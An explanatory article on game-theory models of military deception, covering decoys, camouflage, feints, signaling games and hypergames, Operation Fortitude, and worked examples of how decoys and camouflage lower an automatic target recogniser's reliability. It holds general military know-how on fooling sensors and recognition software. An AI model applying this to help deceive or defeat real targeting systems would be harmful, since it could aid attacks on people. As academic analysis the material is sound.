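# Hypergame and deception-game models of military deception, from human commanders to machine target recognition

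## What is military deception, and how does a game model describe it?

Military deception means misleading an enemy so that he acts, or holds back, in a way that helps the deceiver. According to the U.S. Army field manual *Army Support to Military Deception* (2019), a plan that convinces an enemy commander of something false succeeds only if he then does something useful to the deceiver. He might, for example, keep his armoured reserve in the wrong place for the first 36 hours of an attack.

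Military deception aims to change what someone else does, so it is well suited to game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on other people's decisions. The deceiver is the player who hides, shows or fakes something to influence the other side's action. The receiver is the player who sees the evidence and responds to it, or a system that does so on that player's behalf. Hypergame theory extends the same mathematics to players who are mistaken about which game they are playing.

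The benefit of deception in battle is hard to measure. American joint doctrine draws on figures from the deception scholar Barton Whaley, who compared 124 battles from 1914 to 1969. As reported in *Thinking Through Deception on the Electromagnetic Spectrum* (Posey and Zesinger, 2025), attackers who used neither deception nor surprise inflicted about 1.1 casualties for each one they took. The ratio was 1.3 with deception alone, 2.0 with surprise alone, and 6.3 with both. By these figures, deception helps mostly through surprise. But the figures come from historical battles, not an experiment, and commanders with the time and skill to mount a deception probably had other advantages too.

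### Decoys, camouflage and feints

A decoy is an object or emission that the deceiver wants the enemy to take for a real target. During NATO's air campaign over Kosovo in 1999, Serb forces made one from milk crates, baling wire and green spray paint. According to Gerwehr and Glenn (2002), in *Unweaving the Web*, it drew at least a dozen strikes, because the Serbs rewrapped and repainted it each time the aircraft destroyed it.

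Camouflage hides a real target or makes it look like something else. A net can hide a tank, and the U.S. Army's *Battlefield Deception*, an older manual, describes a missile transporter that its crew has disguised as a large cargo truck. Disguise can also create decoys. Rommel made Volkswagens look like tanks and mixed them with his real armour so that the British would see and count them.

A feint is a real but secondary action meant to mislead the enemy about where or when the main action will come. In 1942, during the battle of Alam Halfa, General Montgomery ordered the British XIII Corps to attack in the south. He wanted to hold a German and an Italian armoured division there because he planned his main attack at El Alamein for the north.

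The U.S. Army uses "feint" only for attacks that make contact with the enemy, and calls a show of force without contact a demonstration. At Okinawa in 1945, a Marine division boarded landing craft off the southeast coast as if to land, while the real landings took place on the west coast. The western force reached its first objectives eight to ten days early. It is unclear whether the demonstration helped because, according to an older U.S. Army manual, nobody knows how the Japanese commander interpreted it.

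Deception can hide something real, as camouflage does, or show something false, as a decoy does. *A Game-Theoretic Taxonomy and Survey of Defensive Deception for Cybersecurity and Privacy* (Pawlick, Colbert and Zhu, 2017) builds on this division, which it takes from Whaley and a co-author, and NATO doctrine has a version of it as well. The receiver needs a different remedy in each case. More searching or a sharper sensor may help the receiver find a camouflaged target. With a decoy, the receiver has already found something and needs to know whether it is genuine. Gerwehr and Glenn point out that another camera of the same kind then only gives the deceiver another chance to get a false target registered, whereas a different kind of sensor might expose the fake.

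Most large deceptions both hide what is real and show what is false. *Like Moths to a False Flame* (Dolan, 2025) describes how a battalion can build a false command post from broken antennas, mock generators and damaged tents, and pipe in vehicle exhaust to give it the right heat, while the real post cuts its emissions. One cable arrangement lets the false post rebroadcast the real post's radio traffic, so the real post can transmit at lower power and the enemy's direction finders pick up the decoy.

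Deceptions also differ in whether they increase or decrease ambiguity for the receiver, a distinction made by Donald Daniel and Katherine Herbig. To increase ambiguity, the deceiver offers several plausible courses of action, and the receiver delays or spreads its forces thin. Posey and Zesinger cite Operation Bodyguard, the Allied plan that kept Hitler guessing between France, Norway and the Balkans (though Operation Fortitude, its best-known component, worked largely by encouraging one wrong answer). Ambiguity-decreasing deception leaves the enemy, in the U.S. Army's phrase, "especially certain and very wrong". In Operation Bolo, over North Vietnam in 1967, American F-4 fighters copied the radio chatter and carried the jamming pods of the less agile F-105 bombers. The North Vietnamese pilots came up to attack what they took for F-105s and lost seven aircraft, while the Americans lost none.

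Let $p$ be the probability that the receiver gives to an attack at place A, when the attack will come at B. Ambiguity-increasing deception pushes $p$ towards one half, and ambiguity-decreasing deception pushes it towards 1. The maxims in American doctrine, which originated in a 1981 CIA research project, favour decreasing ambiguity where possible. This is also harder, because the planner has to know a good deal about how the enemy collects and interprets intelligence. Planners usually get around this by choosing a falsehood that the enemy already half believes, because confirming a belief takes less evidence than overturning one.

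### How a machine recognises a target

The U.S. Army treats enemy sensors as a channel to the enemy commander, who is the person to deceive. Automatic target recognition software, or a "recogniser", now does part of the work between the sensors and the commander. It detects objects in sensor data and labels them as targets or not. Its work can be described in five steps, using a picture from a drone as an example.

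1. Detection. The software searches the picture for regions that stand out from the background and might contain an object.
2. Classification. It compares the features of each region with patterns that it learned from labelled examples, and attaches a label such as "launcher" or "truck".
3. Confidence score. Each label carries a number, usually between 0 and 1, for how strongly the features fit.
4. Threshold. Designers or operators set a cut-off in advance, and the system drops every label that scores below it.
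5. Action. A label above the cut-off triggers whatever the force has connected to it: an alert on an operator's screen, a second look by another drone or, in the most automated weapons, an attack.

Many current recognisers detect and classify in a single pass, but the distinction still helps to show which step a deception affects. Suppose, with invented scores, that the threshold is 0.8 and the recogniser gives a launcher in the open 0.93, a plywood copy 0.86 and a launcher under a net 0.55. The system accepts the open launcher and the copy but rejects the netted one. If the operator lowers the threshold to 0.5, the system also accepts the netted launcher, along with any trucks and farm machinery that score 0.6. No threshold can prevent both false alarms and missed targets as long as some fakes score higher than some real targets.

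A score of 0.86 does not mean an 86 percent chance that the object is a launcher, because that chance depends on how many copies the enemy has fielded, which cannot be determined from the picture alone.

A decoy has to score above the threshold but gains little from scoring far above it. This is consistent with the Modern War Institute's *False Targets, Real Survivability*, which includes weapons with automatic threat recognition among the reasons for buying "good enough" decoys of medium fidelity. The deceiver can also change the score of a real target. Singer and Graham (2025) report in *To China's War Planners, AI is Just Another Thing to Deceive* that Chinese troops are learning to alter how vehicles look to cameras, radar and heat sensors so that an opponent's AI misidentifies them.

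Identifying a target seldom depends on a single recogniser. Dolan describes a procedure used at the U.S. Army's National Training Center, where a resident unit plays the enemy. Radio sensors pick up emissions, analysts classify the source, and a drone goes to confirm the target before the artillery fires. A false command post that only transmits would fool the radio sensors but not the drone, so Dolan's version also has tents and a heat source.

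### A launcher, two sites and one strike

A game model starts with players, the options open to each, and payoffs, numbers that rank the outcomes for each player. A best response is the option that gives a player its highest payoff against a given choice by the other side. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only its own strategy. For two players $V$ and $W$, Pawlick and colleagues write this as $a_V^* \in BR_V(a_W^*)$ and $a_W^* \in BR_W(a_V^*)$, meaning that each player's strategy is a best response to the other's.

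In one example, a deceiver has one missile launcher, which it can hide at site A or site B. An attacker can strike only one site, and a strike on the launcher's site always destroys it. The deceiver gets 1 if the launcher survives and 0 if not, and the attacker gets the reverse. In each cell below, the deceiver's payoff comes first.

| | Attacker strikes A | Attacker strikes B |
|---|---|---|
| Launcher at A | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
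| Launcher at B | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |

No cell is a Nash equilibrium. If the launcher sits at A, the attacker's best response is to strike A, but against a strike on A the deceiver does better at B, and then the attacker prefers B, and so on round the table. The way out is a mixed strategy, in which a player chooses among its options at random with fixed probabilities. Let the deceiver choose A with probability $p$ and the attacker strike A with probability $q$. The chance that the strike destroys the launcher is

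$$pq + (1-p)(1-q).$$

A strike on A succeeds with probability $p$ and a strike on B with probability $1-p$. If $p$ is above one half, the attacker always strikes A, and if $p$ is below one half, it always strikes B. In both cases it succeeds more than half the time, which the deceiver can prevent only by setting $p = 1/2$. The same reasoning applies to the attacker, because if $q$ differs from one half, the deceiver moves the launcher to the site that the attacker strikes less often. So both randomise evenly and the launcher survives half the time. The formula gives one half for any $p$ when $q = 1/2$, and for any $q$ when $p = 1/2$, so neither side gains by changing its strategy alone.

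In the model, an officer randomises by making choices the other side cannot predict. If a crew uses site A six times in ten because the road is better, an attacker who notices can strike site A every time and succeed 60 percent of the time.

The split is even because the two sites in the example are alike. Suppose instead that site B lies under a rock overhang, so a strike there destroys a launcher at B only half the time. If $p$ is the probability that the launcher is at the other site, the attacker is indifferent between the sites when $p = \tfrac{1}{2}(1-p)$, which gives $p = 1/3$. The launcher is at B two-thirds of the time, the attacker strikes B equally often, and the strike succeeds one-third of the time.

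So far the attacker has seen nothing before choosing. Evidence enters through Bayes' rule, which turns a belief held before a piece of evidence (the prior) into a belief held after it (the posterior). If $r$ stands for a report from a recogniser that there is a launcher at A, then

$$P(A \mid r) = \frac{P(r \mid A)\,P(A)}{P(r \mid A)\,P(A) + P(r \mid B)\,P(B)}.$$

Say the recogniser watches site A. It reports a launcher 90 percent of the time when one is there, and 30 percent of the time when the launcher is at B, because rocks and trucks sometimes look right. With a prior of one half, a report lifts the attacker's belief in A to $0.45/0.60 = 0.75$. Silence lowers it to $0.05/0.40 = 0.125$. An attacker who follows the evidence now succeeds 80 percent of the time if the launcher still splits its time evenly. (A deceiver who knew about the sensor would lean towards B, where the attacker would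 succeed only 70 percent of the time.)

A report comes 60 percent of the time, so the attacker's average belief is $0.6 \times 0.75 + 0.4 \times 0.125 = 0.5$, which is the prior. The average belief equals the prior for any receiver that has the probabilities right. A particular report may mislead such a receiver, but on average the reports cannot push its beliefs in the wrong direction.

Now the deceiver sets up a decoy at A whenever the launcher is at B, and the decoy produces a report 90 percent of the time. Reports are then equally likely whether the launcher is at A or B, so the posterior probability that it is at A after a report is $0.45/0.90 = 0.5$. The sensor is now worthless, so both sides are back to choosing at random and the launcher survives half the time.

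That calculation assumes that the attacker knows about the decoy. An attacker who has never considered one still uses the old figure of 30 percent, so after a report from A the attacker puts the probability that the launcher is there at 0.75 and strikes A. A deceiver who realises this has no reason to randomise any more and always keeps the launcher at B and the decoy at A. In 90 percent of cases the sensor reports a launcher at A and the strike hits the decoy. In the other 10 percent there is no report, and the attacker strikes B and destroys the launcher. The launcher's chance of survival rises from 50 to 90 percent with the same decoy and the same sensor.

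Signaling games and hypergames differ in whether the receiver knows that it may be deceived. In a signaling game, the receiver knows that a decoy is possible and how often to expect one, and it discounts reports accordingly, though a report can still lead it to the wrong site. In a hypergame, each player acts on its own understanding of the game, and the receiver's may not include a decoy at all.

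## Can a feint work against an enemy who expects feints?

A feint that uses no resources fails if both sides reason perfectly. Economists call a message that takes no resources to send "cheap talk", and a rational receiver ignores it when one side's gain is the other's loss. Feints can still work when they use up real forces or when some commanders reason imperfectly.

### Why a rational enemy ignores free messages

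In *Deceived while Rational?* (2019), the economist Vincent Crawford explains the problem with a simplified D-Day. The Allies land at either Calais or Normandy, and the Germans can defend only one of them. Landing at an undefended Calais is worth $a$ to the Allies, where $a$ is greater than 1, and landing at an undefended Normandy is worth 1. Landing at the defended place is worth 0, and the Germans lose whatever the Allies gain. The table gives the Allies' payoffs.

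| | Germans defend Calais | Germans defend Normandy |
|---|---|---|
| Allies land at Calais | 0 | $a$ |
| Allies land at Normandy | 1 | 0 |

As in the launcher example, the only equilibrium is mixed. The Allies land at Calais with probability $1/(1+a)$, the Germans defend Normandy with the same probability, and the Allies' average payoff is $a/(1+a)$. If $a = 1.4$, the Allies choose Calais 42 percent of the time and their average payoff is 0.58.

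Now suppose the Allies first send a free message, and that 70 percent of the times they say "Calais" they land at Normandy. Germans who know this habit defend Normandy when they hear "Calais". The Allies then gain only when they do land at Calais, which gives them $0.3 \times 1.4 = 0.42$ on average. They were getting 0.58 without the message, so their habit of lying has hurt them.

Habitually telling the truth would also hurt the Allies. The Germans' average loss is highest when they put the chance of Calais at 42 percent, so any message that shifts that estimate either way helps them. The Allies therefore do best to keep their message uninformative, and the Germans do best to ignore it.

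But Crawford points out that cheap deceptions do succeed in the real world, even between enemies, so something in this argument has to give.

### Feints that use up real forces

Troops used in a feint cannot fight in the real attack. *Feints* (Hendricks and McAfee, 2006) builds a signaling game on this tradeoff. The usual solution to such a game is a version of the Nash equilibrium for cases where one player knows something the other does not. *Game-Theoretic Analysis of Cyber Deception* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2019) defines it by two conditions: each player's strategy must be the best available given the other's, and the receiver's beliefs must follow from Bayes' rule and the deceiver's actual strategy.

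In Hendricks and McAfee's model, the deceiver is the attacker, who has one unit of force and sends a share $x$ to place A and the rest to place B. The attacker, but not the receiver, knows $q$, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much the battle at A matters compared with the battle at B.

The receiver sees only a signal, "A" or "B", about which place is getting the larger force. The probability of the signal "A" is $p(x)$. It rises with $x$, treats the two places alike, and equals 0 when the deceiver sends nothing to A. A deceiver that puts everything in one place therefore always gives itself away. The receiver has one unit of force as well, and puts a share $y_A$ of it at A after the signal "A", or $y_B$ after the signal "B". The deceiver's expected payoff is

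$$(2q-1)\,\big[\,x - p(x)\,y_A - (1-p(x))\,y_B\,\big].$$

The bracket is the deceiver's force at A minus the receiver's average force there. The factor $2q-1$ is positive when A matters more and negative when B does. The receiver wants to put its force wherever the deceiver's real interest lies.

A deceiver that cares about A wants the receiver to think it cares about B, and a deceiver that cares about B wants the reverse. In most signaling models, by contrast, every type of sender wants to be taken for the same type, as when every established firm wants its rivals to think its costs are low.

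Here the receiver cannot ignore the evidence as it could ignore a message that takes no resources to send. If it did, the deceiver would stop using troops for feints, the evidence would become accurate, and the receiver should then pay attention to it again.

### Small feints and large ones

Suppose that only A matters ($q = 1$) and that the receiver sends its whole force wherever the signal points. On average, the receiver then has $p(x)$ of its force at A, and the deceiver's payoff is $x - p(x)$. If $p(x) = x$, the average payoff is zero however the deceiver splits its force, because the receiver matches that split on average. Hendricks and McAfee use $p(x) = x$ to separate two kinds of signal.

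If $x$ is the share of the force at A, the real target, and $p(x)$ is the chance that the signal points to A, they call the signal "noisy" when $p(x)$ is closer to one half than $x$ is. A small diversion then leaves the receiver very unsure where the larger force is. In an invented example, $p(x) = \tfrac{1}{2} + 4(x-\tfrac{1}{2})^3$ and the receiver is risk-neutral. The deceiver adds force at A until any more would raise the chance of detection as fast as it raises the attacking force, which happens when $p'(x) = 1$. This gives $x = 0.79$, so 21 percent of the force goes to the feint. The signal is correct only 60 percent of the time, and the deceiver's payoff is 0.19.

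In this equilibrium, the deceiver feints every time and always by the same amount. The receiver knows the size of the feint but not which of the two forces is the feint. The receiver still follows the signal, since a signal that is right 60 percent of the time is better than none.

A signal is "revealing" if $p(x)$ is further from one half than $x$ is. Small feints do not work when the signal is revealing. With the invented curve $p(x) = 3x^2 - 2x^3$, a deceiver that diverts 21 percent of its force still produces the correct signal 89 percent of the time. To mislead the receiver, it has to send most of its force to the place it does not care about.

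If the deceiver feinted every time, the receiver would learn to infer the opposite of what the signal suggests, and if it always attacked openly, the receiver would meet it at full strength, so the deceiver randomises. Sometimes it sends everything to A, and sometimes it sends a share $x_1$, less than half, and uses the main force as the diversion. Hendricks and McAfee compare this to an American football play in which the blockers and runners all go one way while the quarterback hides the ball and jogs off, unprotected, in the other direction.

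The deceiver will randomise only if both options pay the same, which requires the receiver to respond to the signal "A" by putting

$$y_A = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1-x_1}{2\,(1-p(x_1))}$$

of its force at A, and $y_B = 1 - y_A$ after the signal "B". In the example, $x_1$ is 0.25, which produces the false signal 84 percent of the time. The receiver sends 94 percent of its force where the signal points and the deceiver's payoff is 0.06, whether it feints or not.

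Hendricks and McAfee describe these large feints as infrequent, though their frequency depends on how cautious the receiver is. In the example, the deceiver has to feint 59 percent of the time against a risk-neutral receiver, and 23 percent of the time against a fairly cautious one, whose benefit from force at the right place grows with the square root of that force. The cautious receiver would like to split its forces more evenly, so it will commit 94 percent to one place only if the signal is fairly trustworthy.

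The receiver's caution doesn't affect the deceiver's payoff in this case, but it does when the signal is noisy, because a cautious receiver spreads its forces more evenly and leaves the important place weaker.

### Why a more revealing signal can help the deceiver

One would expect the deceiver always to prefer a receiver that sees less. The table shows the deceiver's payoff when only A matters and the receiver is risk-neutral. The top and bottom rows are the extremes that Hendricks and McAfee work out, and the second and fourth are the two invented curves.

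| How well the signal shows which force is larger | Share of force sent to the real target | Deceiver's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Hardly at all | Nearly everything | 0.50 |
| Poorly (noisy example) | 79 percent | 0.19 |
| $p(x) = x$ | Any split | 0 |
| Well (revealing example) | Everything, or 25 percent | 0.06 |
| Almost perfectly | Everything, or just under half | 0.25 |

Better observation hurts the deceiver down to the middle row. Below that it helps, because the signal shows where the larger force is, and the deceiver controls that. In the fourth row, the deceiver has to divert three-quarters of its force, and the feint still fails 16 percent of the time. When the signal is almost perfect, the deceiver needs to divert only slightly more than half, and the false signal is almost certain.

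Hendricks and McAfee prove that this holds for revealing signals in general. For noisy signals, they prove that the deceiver prefers more noise only when the receiver is risk-neutral.

The deceiver can sometimes choose how visible its attack is. An attack by stealth bombers is harder to locate in advance than one by conventional bombers, and an air attack is harder to locate than a ground attack. If the enemy can already tell easily where the larger force is, a slightly stealthier attack leaves the deceiver worse off. Stealth helps only if it makes the enemy's signal noisy enough.

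### When some commanders are less than fully rational

Crawford's model keeps the free message and the D-Day game above, but each side might now have one of several kinds of commander. Neither side knows which kind it faces, although both know how common each kind is. The model appeared first in lecture slides, *Lying for Strategic Advantage* (Crawford, 2001), and then in an article of the same title (Crawford, 2003).

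Some commanders reason in a few fixed steps, starting from what the message literally says. German "believers" defend the place the message names, and "inverters" defend the other one. A German who thinks "they want us to assume this is a bluff" counts as a believer, because two reversals bring him back to defending the place named.

Simple commanders on the Allied side may lie or tell the truth, but they always land at Calais. Most choose this bigger prize because they feel sure they can predict how the Germans will take the message. Some tell the truth because they expect the Germans to assume a lie. Crawford gives an example from the Chinese novel *Three Kingdoms*, in which the general Kongming lights campfires on the road where he is waiting in ambush. His enemy, Cao Cao, takes them for a bluff and walks into the ambush. The economist Joel Sobel argues more generally that deception does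 not require lying.

The remaining commanders are "sophisticated". They are fully rational and know the proportions of the other kinds. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 45 percent of German commanders are believers, 15 percent inverters and 40 percent sophisticated. A sophisticated Allied commander has two sensible plans:

- Say "Normandy" and land at Calais. This catches only the believers, so it yields $1.4 \times 0.45 = 0.63$.
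- Say "Calais" and land at Normandy. This catches the believers and, as it turns out, the sophisticated Germans too, so it yields $0.45 + 0.40 = 0.85$.

The second plan relies on a sophisticated German choosing to defend Calais. Suppose that 20 percent of Allied commanders are sophisticated, 20 percent are truth-tellers and 60 percent are liars. The liars say "Normandy", so a German who hears "Calais" is equally likely to face a truth-teller, who will land at Calais, or a sophisticated commander, who will land at Normandy. If he defends Calais, he has an even chance of losing 1, for an average loss of 0.5. If he defends Normandy, he has an even chance of losing 1.4, for an average loss of 0.7. He therefore defends Calais, although he knows that the landing is just as likely to be at Normandy.

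Whether the sophisticated German has been deceived depends partly on what "deceived" means. He defends the wrong place when he meets a sophisticated opponent, but his beliefs are accurate and he could not have done better with what he knew. Crawford writes in the abstract of the 2003 article that the rational players in such cases "are not themselves fooled", but in the 2019 lecture he calls them "deceived", putting the word in quotation marks himself.

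This equilibrium requires that few Allied commanders are sophisticated and that not too many Germans are believers. When $a = 1.4$, believers are three times as common as inverters, and liars are three times as common as truth-tellers, Crawford's limits are 26 percent for sophisticated Allied commanders and 58 percent for German believers. If more than 58 percent of Germans are believers, the Allies in Crawford's 2001 slides feint at Normandy and land at Calais. Crawford thought this case less realistic, and in 2019 he said that no sensible equilibrium has a sophisticated commander going for the bigger prize. When sophisticated commanders are common on both sides, everyone's average payoff is the same as it would be without messages.

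Some experimental evidence suggests that people believe messages too readily. In an experiment by Wang, Spezio and Camerer, which Crawford describes, a sender saw a number from 1 to 5 and sent a message about it to a receiver, who then chose a number and earned most by matching the true one. In one version, the sender did best if the receiver's choice was two higher than the true number. The only equilibrium was for the receiver to ignore the message and choose 3. In practice, senders were more truthful than the equilibrium predicts, and receivers believed them too often. But the two players' interests were only partly opposed, and laboratory players don't have weeks to argue over the evidence, as a general staff might.

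### Operation Fortitude

Both accounts try to explain Operation Fortitude, the 1944 deception meant to keep the Germans fortifying the Pas de Calais, the coast around Calais, while the Allies prepared to land in Normandy. According to Hendricks and McAfee, the Allies invented a U.S. army group under General George Patton, with plywood aircraft, inflatable tanks near Dover and rubber landing craft in the Thames estuary. They sent large amounts of coded radio traffic from the invented force for the Germans to intercept, and real units held manoeuvres nearby. The Allies also passed false information to known enemy agents and dropped twice as many bombs on Calais as on Normandy.

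After the landing on 6 June, the German high command believed that Normandy was the diversion and that the real invasion was still to come at Calais. Nineteen German divisions stayed in the Pas de Calais. (This is a short history in an economics paper, and Crawford warns that the real events were much more complex.)

Hendricks and McAfee treat Fortitude as a case of noisy observation. On their account, German commanders knew that the Allies would divert something, and they knew roughly how much and how unreliable their own intelligence was. They divided their forces almost equally, with slightly more where the evidence pointed. They got it wrong because the evidence happened to point the wrong way, as it does 40 percent of the time in the noisy example above.

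This account does not fully explain why the Germans were so confident. In the same example, a German commander who receives the false signal should think Calais only 60 percent likely, but the high command was reportedly convinced that Normandy was a diversion.

Crawford also argues that most of Fortitude took few resources, so it was more like a message than a large diversion of force. He adds that the model does not explain why the Allies feinted at Calais and landed at Normandy instead of the other way round. Hendricks and McAfee address a similar point when they mention that making Calais the easier target in an earlier version made no qualitative difference. But the Allies still choose the location at random in that version, and Crawford thinks an explanation should not leave the choice to chance. Finally, he finds it a strain to assume that, in a game played only once, each side knows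 that the other is rational and knows the other's exact probabilities.

In Crawford's account, the German commanders may have taken the evidence at face value, or they may have understood that it could be false and defended Calais anyway, because losing Calais would be worse than losing Normandy. The high command's reported belief fits the first possibility better. The account also explains why the Allies settled for the less valuable landing place, since the Germans risked more by wrongly dismissing a threat to Calais than a threat to Normandy.

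But this explanation depends on proportions of believers, inverters and sophisticated commanders that nobody measured in 1944. Crawford argues that his numbers are plausible and that commanders could learn such proportions from earlier conflicts. One landing is not enough evidence to tell whether he is right. The rubber tanks and false radio traffic were cheap, as Crawford says, but the bombing of Calais used real aircraft and bombs, which is the kind of cost Hendricks and McAfee have in mind.

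Both models also end when the attack comes, whereas much of Fortitude's benefit came afterwards, while the nineteen divisions waited. Hendricks and McAfee briefly describe a business variant that seems closer to this, in which a firm releases an inferior product first and its rival, aware that it may be a decoy, holds back some resources for the real one. A German commander who suspected a feint might have kept a reserve at Calais for the same reason. All of these accounts assume that the defender knows a feint is possible, which a hypergame does not require.

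### What better surveillance would change

Better sensors would have made much of Fortitude harder. If a camera is close enough to show that a tank is made of rubber, the deceiver needs better decoys or real tanks. The camera helps much less against a feint by real troops, because correctly identifying their tanks doesn't tell the defender whether the main attack will come from there.

The table suggests that a receiver with a nearly perfect view of which force is larger is better off than one that can see hardly anything, since the deceiver's payoff is 0.25 instead of 0.50. But improving a sensor that is already fairly good may increase the deceiver's payoff from feints. The receiver also has to trust the better sensor less. It sends 94 percent of its force where the signal points in the revealing example, but only 75 percent when the signal is nearly perfect, because the deceiver can then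 easily produce a false one.

These results depend on the signal showing only which force is larger. A receiver that could see the exact split, say 75 to 25, could copy it and hold the deceiver to a payoff of zero without knowing which battle mattered. Copying the split would take a force as large as the deceiver's and enough time to move it. The receiver has both in the model, but a real defender may not. More detailed but still imperfect information does not necessarily help the receiver either. Hendricks and McAfee report that, under certain conditions, a signal with many possible values works just like one with two.

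If the receiver responds to a nearly perfect signal by sending its whole force to the place the signal indicates, the deceiver can put just over half its own force at a decoy location and attack the real target unopposed with the rest. This gives the deceiver a payoff of almost 0.5, the same as against a receiver that can see almost nothing.

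## When do decoys and camouflage beat an imperfect sensor?

Decoys deter an attacker when they reduce the expected gain from a strike below its cost. This depends on the number of decoys, how often the attacker's recogniser classifies them as real targets, and the price of a munition.

### One launcher and nine decoys

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a deceiver has one real launcher and nine decoys. Destroying the launcher is worth 100 to the attacker, and destroying a decoy is worth nothing. A munition costs 20 and always destroys the object it hits. The recogniser labels the real launcher correctly 90 percent of the time, and wrongly labels a share $f$ of the decoys as launchers. The chance that a labelled object is real is then

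$$\frac{0.9}{0.9 + 9f}.$$

A strike on a labelled object is worthwhile if 100 times the chance that the object is real covers the cost of the munition, so the chance has to be at least 0.2. The decoys therefore deter a rational attacker only if $f$, the share of them that the recogniser accepts, is more than 0.4. If the recogniser accepts a quarter of them, 29 percent of the labelled objects are real and the attacker gains about 9 per strike on average, but the attacker needs about 3.5 munitions for each real target.

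If the recogniser cannot tell the decoys from the launcher at all, $f$ is 0.9 and only one labelled object in ten is real. A strike then loses 10 on average. An attacker who has tested the recogniser only on ranges without decoys might believe that 90 percent of labelled objects are real, and so expect to gain 70 per strike.

The launcher is not necessarily safer when the attacker is mistaken. With one munition, a mistaken attacker hits the launcher about one time in ten. With enough munitions for every labelled object, it destroys the launcher 90 percent of the time but spends too much on munitions. An attacker who knows the odds doesn't fire. So a deceiver who wants to drain the enemy's stocks should keep the decoys secret, while one who mainly wants to protect the launcher may do better if the enemy knows there are nine decoys.

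Camouflage on the real launcher makes the decoys more effective. If a net cuts the chance that the recogniser labels the launcher correctly from 90 to 45 percent, an object labelled as a launcher is less likely to be real, and the decoys deter the attacker once the recogniser mistakes more than 20 percent of them for launchers.

Cheap munitions make deterrence much harder. If a munition costs 2, a strike is worthwhile even when only one labelled object in fifty is real, so the deceiver needs more than 49 perfect decoys for each launcher. But an attacker with few munitions loses more than the price of each one it fires, because it cannot use that munition elsewhere. *A Duel Involving False Targets* deals with this kind of scarcity, though there the defender has a limited number of weapons and must decide whether to fire at contacts that may be false. The attacker chooses when to attack, and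 can change the time as the defender uses up weapons.

*Effectiveness of Imperfect Decoys*, a 1968 operations research paper, calculates real targets' chance of survival from the number of real targets and decoys, how well the enemy can tell them apart, and how effective the enemy's missiles are.

*Optimal Honeypot Ratio and Convergent Fictitious-Play Learning in Signaling Games* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) lets the deceiver respond as well. Its decoys are honeypots, fake computers that a defender adds to a network to attract intruders. Real computers look busy or idle depending on their work, so the deceiver controls only how the honeypots look. When honeypots are rare, they always look busy and the intruder attacks everything. Once their share passes a cut-off, they look idle some of the time, and the intruder leaves some of the busy-looking computers alone. With the launcher's numbers,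 and decoys that the recogniser always accepts, the paper's formula gives a cut-off of 78 percent decoys, or 3.6 for each launcher.

### Decoys or protection?

Money spent on decoys could instead go to bunkers or air defence. Levitin and Hausken (2009), in *False targets efficiency in defense strategy*, model a deceiver with one real object who divides a budget between protecting it and deploying false targets. The attacker cannot tell the targets apart and decides how many to attack.

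Models of this kind use a contest success function, a rule that turns each side's effort at a target into a chance of destroying it. In the simplest rule, the chance is the attacker's share of the total effort there. Suppose each side has 10 units to spend and a decoy costs 1. Without decoys, the attacker destroys the object half the time. If the deceiver buys $h$ decoys and puts the rest into protection, the attacker does best to spread its effort over all $h+1$ targets, and its chance of success is

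$$\frac{10}{10 + (h+1)(10-h)}.$$

Four or five decoys reduce this chance to 25 percent. With nine decoys, the deceiver has only one unit left for protection, and the chance returns to 50 percent.

The attacker should sometimes leave some targets alone. If the effect of each side's effort grows with its square, which favors concentrating effort, the defender still does best with four decoys, but the attacker does best to strike only two of the five targets. The attacker then succeeds 16 percent of the time.

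These figures assume that the attacker cannot first remove the decoys with little effort. In a later model by Levitin and Hausken (2011), false targets take much less effort to destroy than real ones. The attacker can then attack twice, first using as little effort as possible to clear false targets, then putting the rest into whatever survives. In the example with four decoys, suppose 2 units are enough to clear them all. The attacker then has 8 units against the 6 protecting the real object and succeeds 57 percent of the time instead of 25.

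The deceiver can respond by making the decoys tougher. This may make the double attack ineffective if there are few decoys and extra effort adds little to the chance of destroying a target. Levitin and Hausken (2013), in *Is it wise to leave some false targets unprotected?*, consider a deceiver who protects only some of the decoys. A decoy is of little use if a light first attack destroys it, however convincing it looked.

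Other work in this group gives the two sides more ways to use their budgets. In *Preventive strike vs. false targets and protection in defense strategy*, the deceiver can also spend part of its budget on striking first, but an attacker that survives retaliates. *Double intelligence contests vs. Impact contest in defending genuine object* drops the assumption that the attacker can't tell the targets apart. In that model, the attacker's chance of identifying a target depends on its own spending on intelligence and the deceiver's spending on disinformation.

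In the 2009 model, both sides are fully rational and have complete information, including the other side's budget, which a real attacker would have to estimate.

### Three defence units and two targets

A deceiver can also mislead an attacker about where its defences are. *Deception in Non-Cooperative Games with Partial Information* (Hespanha, Ateşkan and Kızılocak, 2000) models a deceiver that divides three defence units between two equally valuable targets, A and B. The attacker strikes one target. Its loss is 0 if no unit defends that target, $c_1$ if one does, $c_2$ if two do and 1 if all three do, with $0 < c_1 \le c_2 < 1$. The attacker tries to minimise this loss and the deceiver tries to maximise it.

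If the attacker sees nothing, both sides randomise. The deceiver can put all three units at one target, which costs the attacker 1 half the time and nothing the other half. Or it can split them two and one, for an average cost of $(c_1+c_2)/2$. The deceiver picks the better of the two, so the value of the game, meaning the average cost when both sides play well, is

$$\max\left\{\frac{c_1+c_2}{2},\ \frac{1}{2}\right\}.$$

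With the invented values $c_1 = 0.4$ and $c_2 = 0.8$, splitting is better and the value is 0.6.

Now the deceiver may reveal one of its units, and the attacker sees only that unit. Hespanha and colleagues sort the attacker's main options into three kinds. A blind attacker ignores what it sees, a naive attacker avoids the target where it sees a unit, and a counter-deceptive attacker attacks that target, assuming the deceiver has revealed its weaker position. The table gives the attacker's average cost when the deceiver places two units at one target and one at the other.

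| | Deceiver shows a unit at the weaker target | Deceiver shows a unit at the stronger target |
|---|---|---|
| Blind attacker | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Naive attacker | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Counter-deceptive attacker | 0.4 | 0.8 |

The lower two rows have the same structure as the game of one launcher and two sites, so either side can be exploited if it is predictable. In one equilibrium, the deceiver shows a unit at the weaker target half the time and at the stronger target the other half, so the sighting carries no information and the value is still 0.6. In another, the deceiver shows nothing, so the attacker must choose without information, and the value is the same.

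Hespanha and colleagues call it a paradox that deception becomes useless against an intelligent attacker when the deceiver can heavily manipulate the attacker's information. The attacker ignores that information because the deceiver chose all of it, as with the free messages about Calais and Normandy.

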